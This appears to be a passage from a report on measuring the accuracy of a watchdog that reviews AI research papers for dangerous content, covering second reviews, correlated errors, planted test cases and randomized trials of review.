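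A second review of the flagged papers makes the flags much more accurate. If the second reviewers have the same error rates and judge independently, they flag 80% of the 24 dangerous papers, or about 19, and 5% of the 1,499 safe ones, or about 75. About 20% of the remaining flags are then correct. The extra work is small, because the second reviewers read only about 5% of the original papers.

The second review releases about 1,424 safe papers that the watchdog would otherwise have blocked, but it also lets through about five more dangerous ones. Together with the six that the first review misses, the watchdog misses about 11 of the 30 dangerous papers.

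These figures depend on the two reviews being independent, which is unlikely. A safe paper may frighten the first reviewer because its title is alarming or its method sounds dangerous, and the second reviewer could react the same way. The table shows the effect if the second reviewer sometimes repeats the first one's verdict and otherwise judges independently. A correlation of 0.5 means the second reviewer repeats the verdict half the time.

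| Correlation between the reviews | Dangerous papers flagged twice | Safe papers flagged twice | Share of these flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 75 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 217 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 787 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 24 | 1,499 | 1.6% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the number of safe papers that remain flagged. It also makes the second reviewer reject fewer correct flags, so slightly more dangerous papers stay on the list. But it makes the reviewers more likely to miss the same dangerous papers, so a second review of the unflagged papers would find fewer of those the first had missed.

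At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' ethics flags was about 0.11, based on the published counts. Some of that correlation probably came from papers that had real ethical problems, so the correlation between the committees' mistakes may have been lower. But neither committee knew what the other had decided. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's warning may be much more likely to agree, so a watchdog should hide the first verdict. It could also choose a second reviewer with a different background, such as a security engineer to check a biologist's judgement.

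### A measurement plan for an AI watchdog

A watchdog could begin measuring its accuracy with planted test cases. Someone outside the watchdog would write realistic submissions, some clearly dangerous and some that look similar but are harmless, and mix them in with the real ones. GAO used a similar method in its 2009 test with an invented medical device.

Real papers alone would make a poor test of a watchdog. If one in 1,000 papers is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one on average, and even experts might not recognise it. If testers planted 50 dangers among the papers and the watchdog caught 40, they could be 95% confident that its true detection rate for such cases was between about 67% and 89%. With 200 planted and 160 caught, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

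The test cases should not give attackers new ideas. Test writers could use old weaknesses that defenders have already fixed, or a plausible but false claim to have found a dangerous method. They would need to change the cases regularly, because reviewers who learned what the tests looked like could do well on them without getting better at their real work. SACHRP warns about this effect, citing schools that teach to the test. Reviewers should also know from the start that some submissions may be tests, but not which ones.

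The watchdog could send a random 10% of its cases to two separate teams, as NeurIPS did, to measure how much a decision depends on the reviewer. Comparing the teams' flags can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. At NeurIPS, one committee flagged three of the 22 papers that the other had flagged, or about 14%. If that committee found the same share of all the papers with problems, and its 23 flags were all correct, there were about 169 such papers.

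This method, which ecologists use to count animals, works only if the flags are correct and the teams judge independently. Many ethics flags at NeurIPS were mistaken, so 169 is probably much too high. The estimate is also very imprecise because it depends on an overlap of three papers. An overlap of five would reduce it to 101. A watchdog should have experts check the flags first and combine several years of data.

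The watchdog should publish how long each decision took, counting from the day of submission and including any wait for the applicants' answers. An average would hide the worst cases, so the watchdog should also publish the median and the time taken by the slowest tenth. The full list of times would let outsiders see whether decisions bunch up just before a deadline, as FDA approvals did. The watchdog should also report how many hours its reviewers and the applicants spent on each case.

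The watchdog could find some errors that the tests missed by following up cleared and refused cases. For a cleared paper or model, it could look for known misuse after one year and again after three. For a refused one, it could check whether another team had published the same finding. If one had and no harm followed, the refusal probably achieved little. If the finding never appeared, the watchdog would not know whether it had prevented harm or suppressed something useful.

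A clean record among cleared papers would also be weak evidence that review works. Suppose one paper in 1,000 is dangerous and every dangerous paper leads to visible harm. Even without review, a group of 1,000 papers would have a 37% chance of causing no harm. In reality, most dangerous papers probably wouldn't lead to harm that anyone could trace, so even an ineffective watchdog might have a clean record for years.

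The plan therefore needs a comparison with unreviewed work. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to volunteer, as may companies trying to improve a bad reputation. Introducing review gradually, and choosing at random which conferences or research groups join first, would be better. The Gujarat pollution experiment showed how much can be learned from random assignment, though pollution is far easier to measure than a harm that may never occur. Work with an obvious serious danger should be reviewed wherever it comes from, so the comparison would cover only the rest.

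Even a large trial would include too few harmful papers to show whether review prevents them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that review had cut the rate of harmful papers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 papers in each group. NeurIPS received fewer than half the papers needed for one group in its main track in 2025. The trial would have to measure something more common, such as how many authors removed dangerous details or restricted access to their code. Experts who didn't know which papers had gone through review could compare the published versions and judge how much each would help an attacker.
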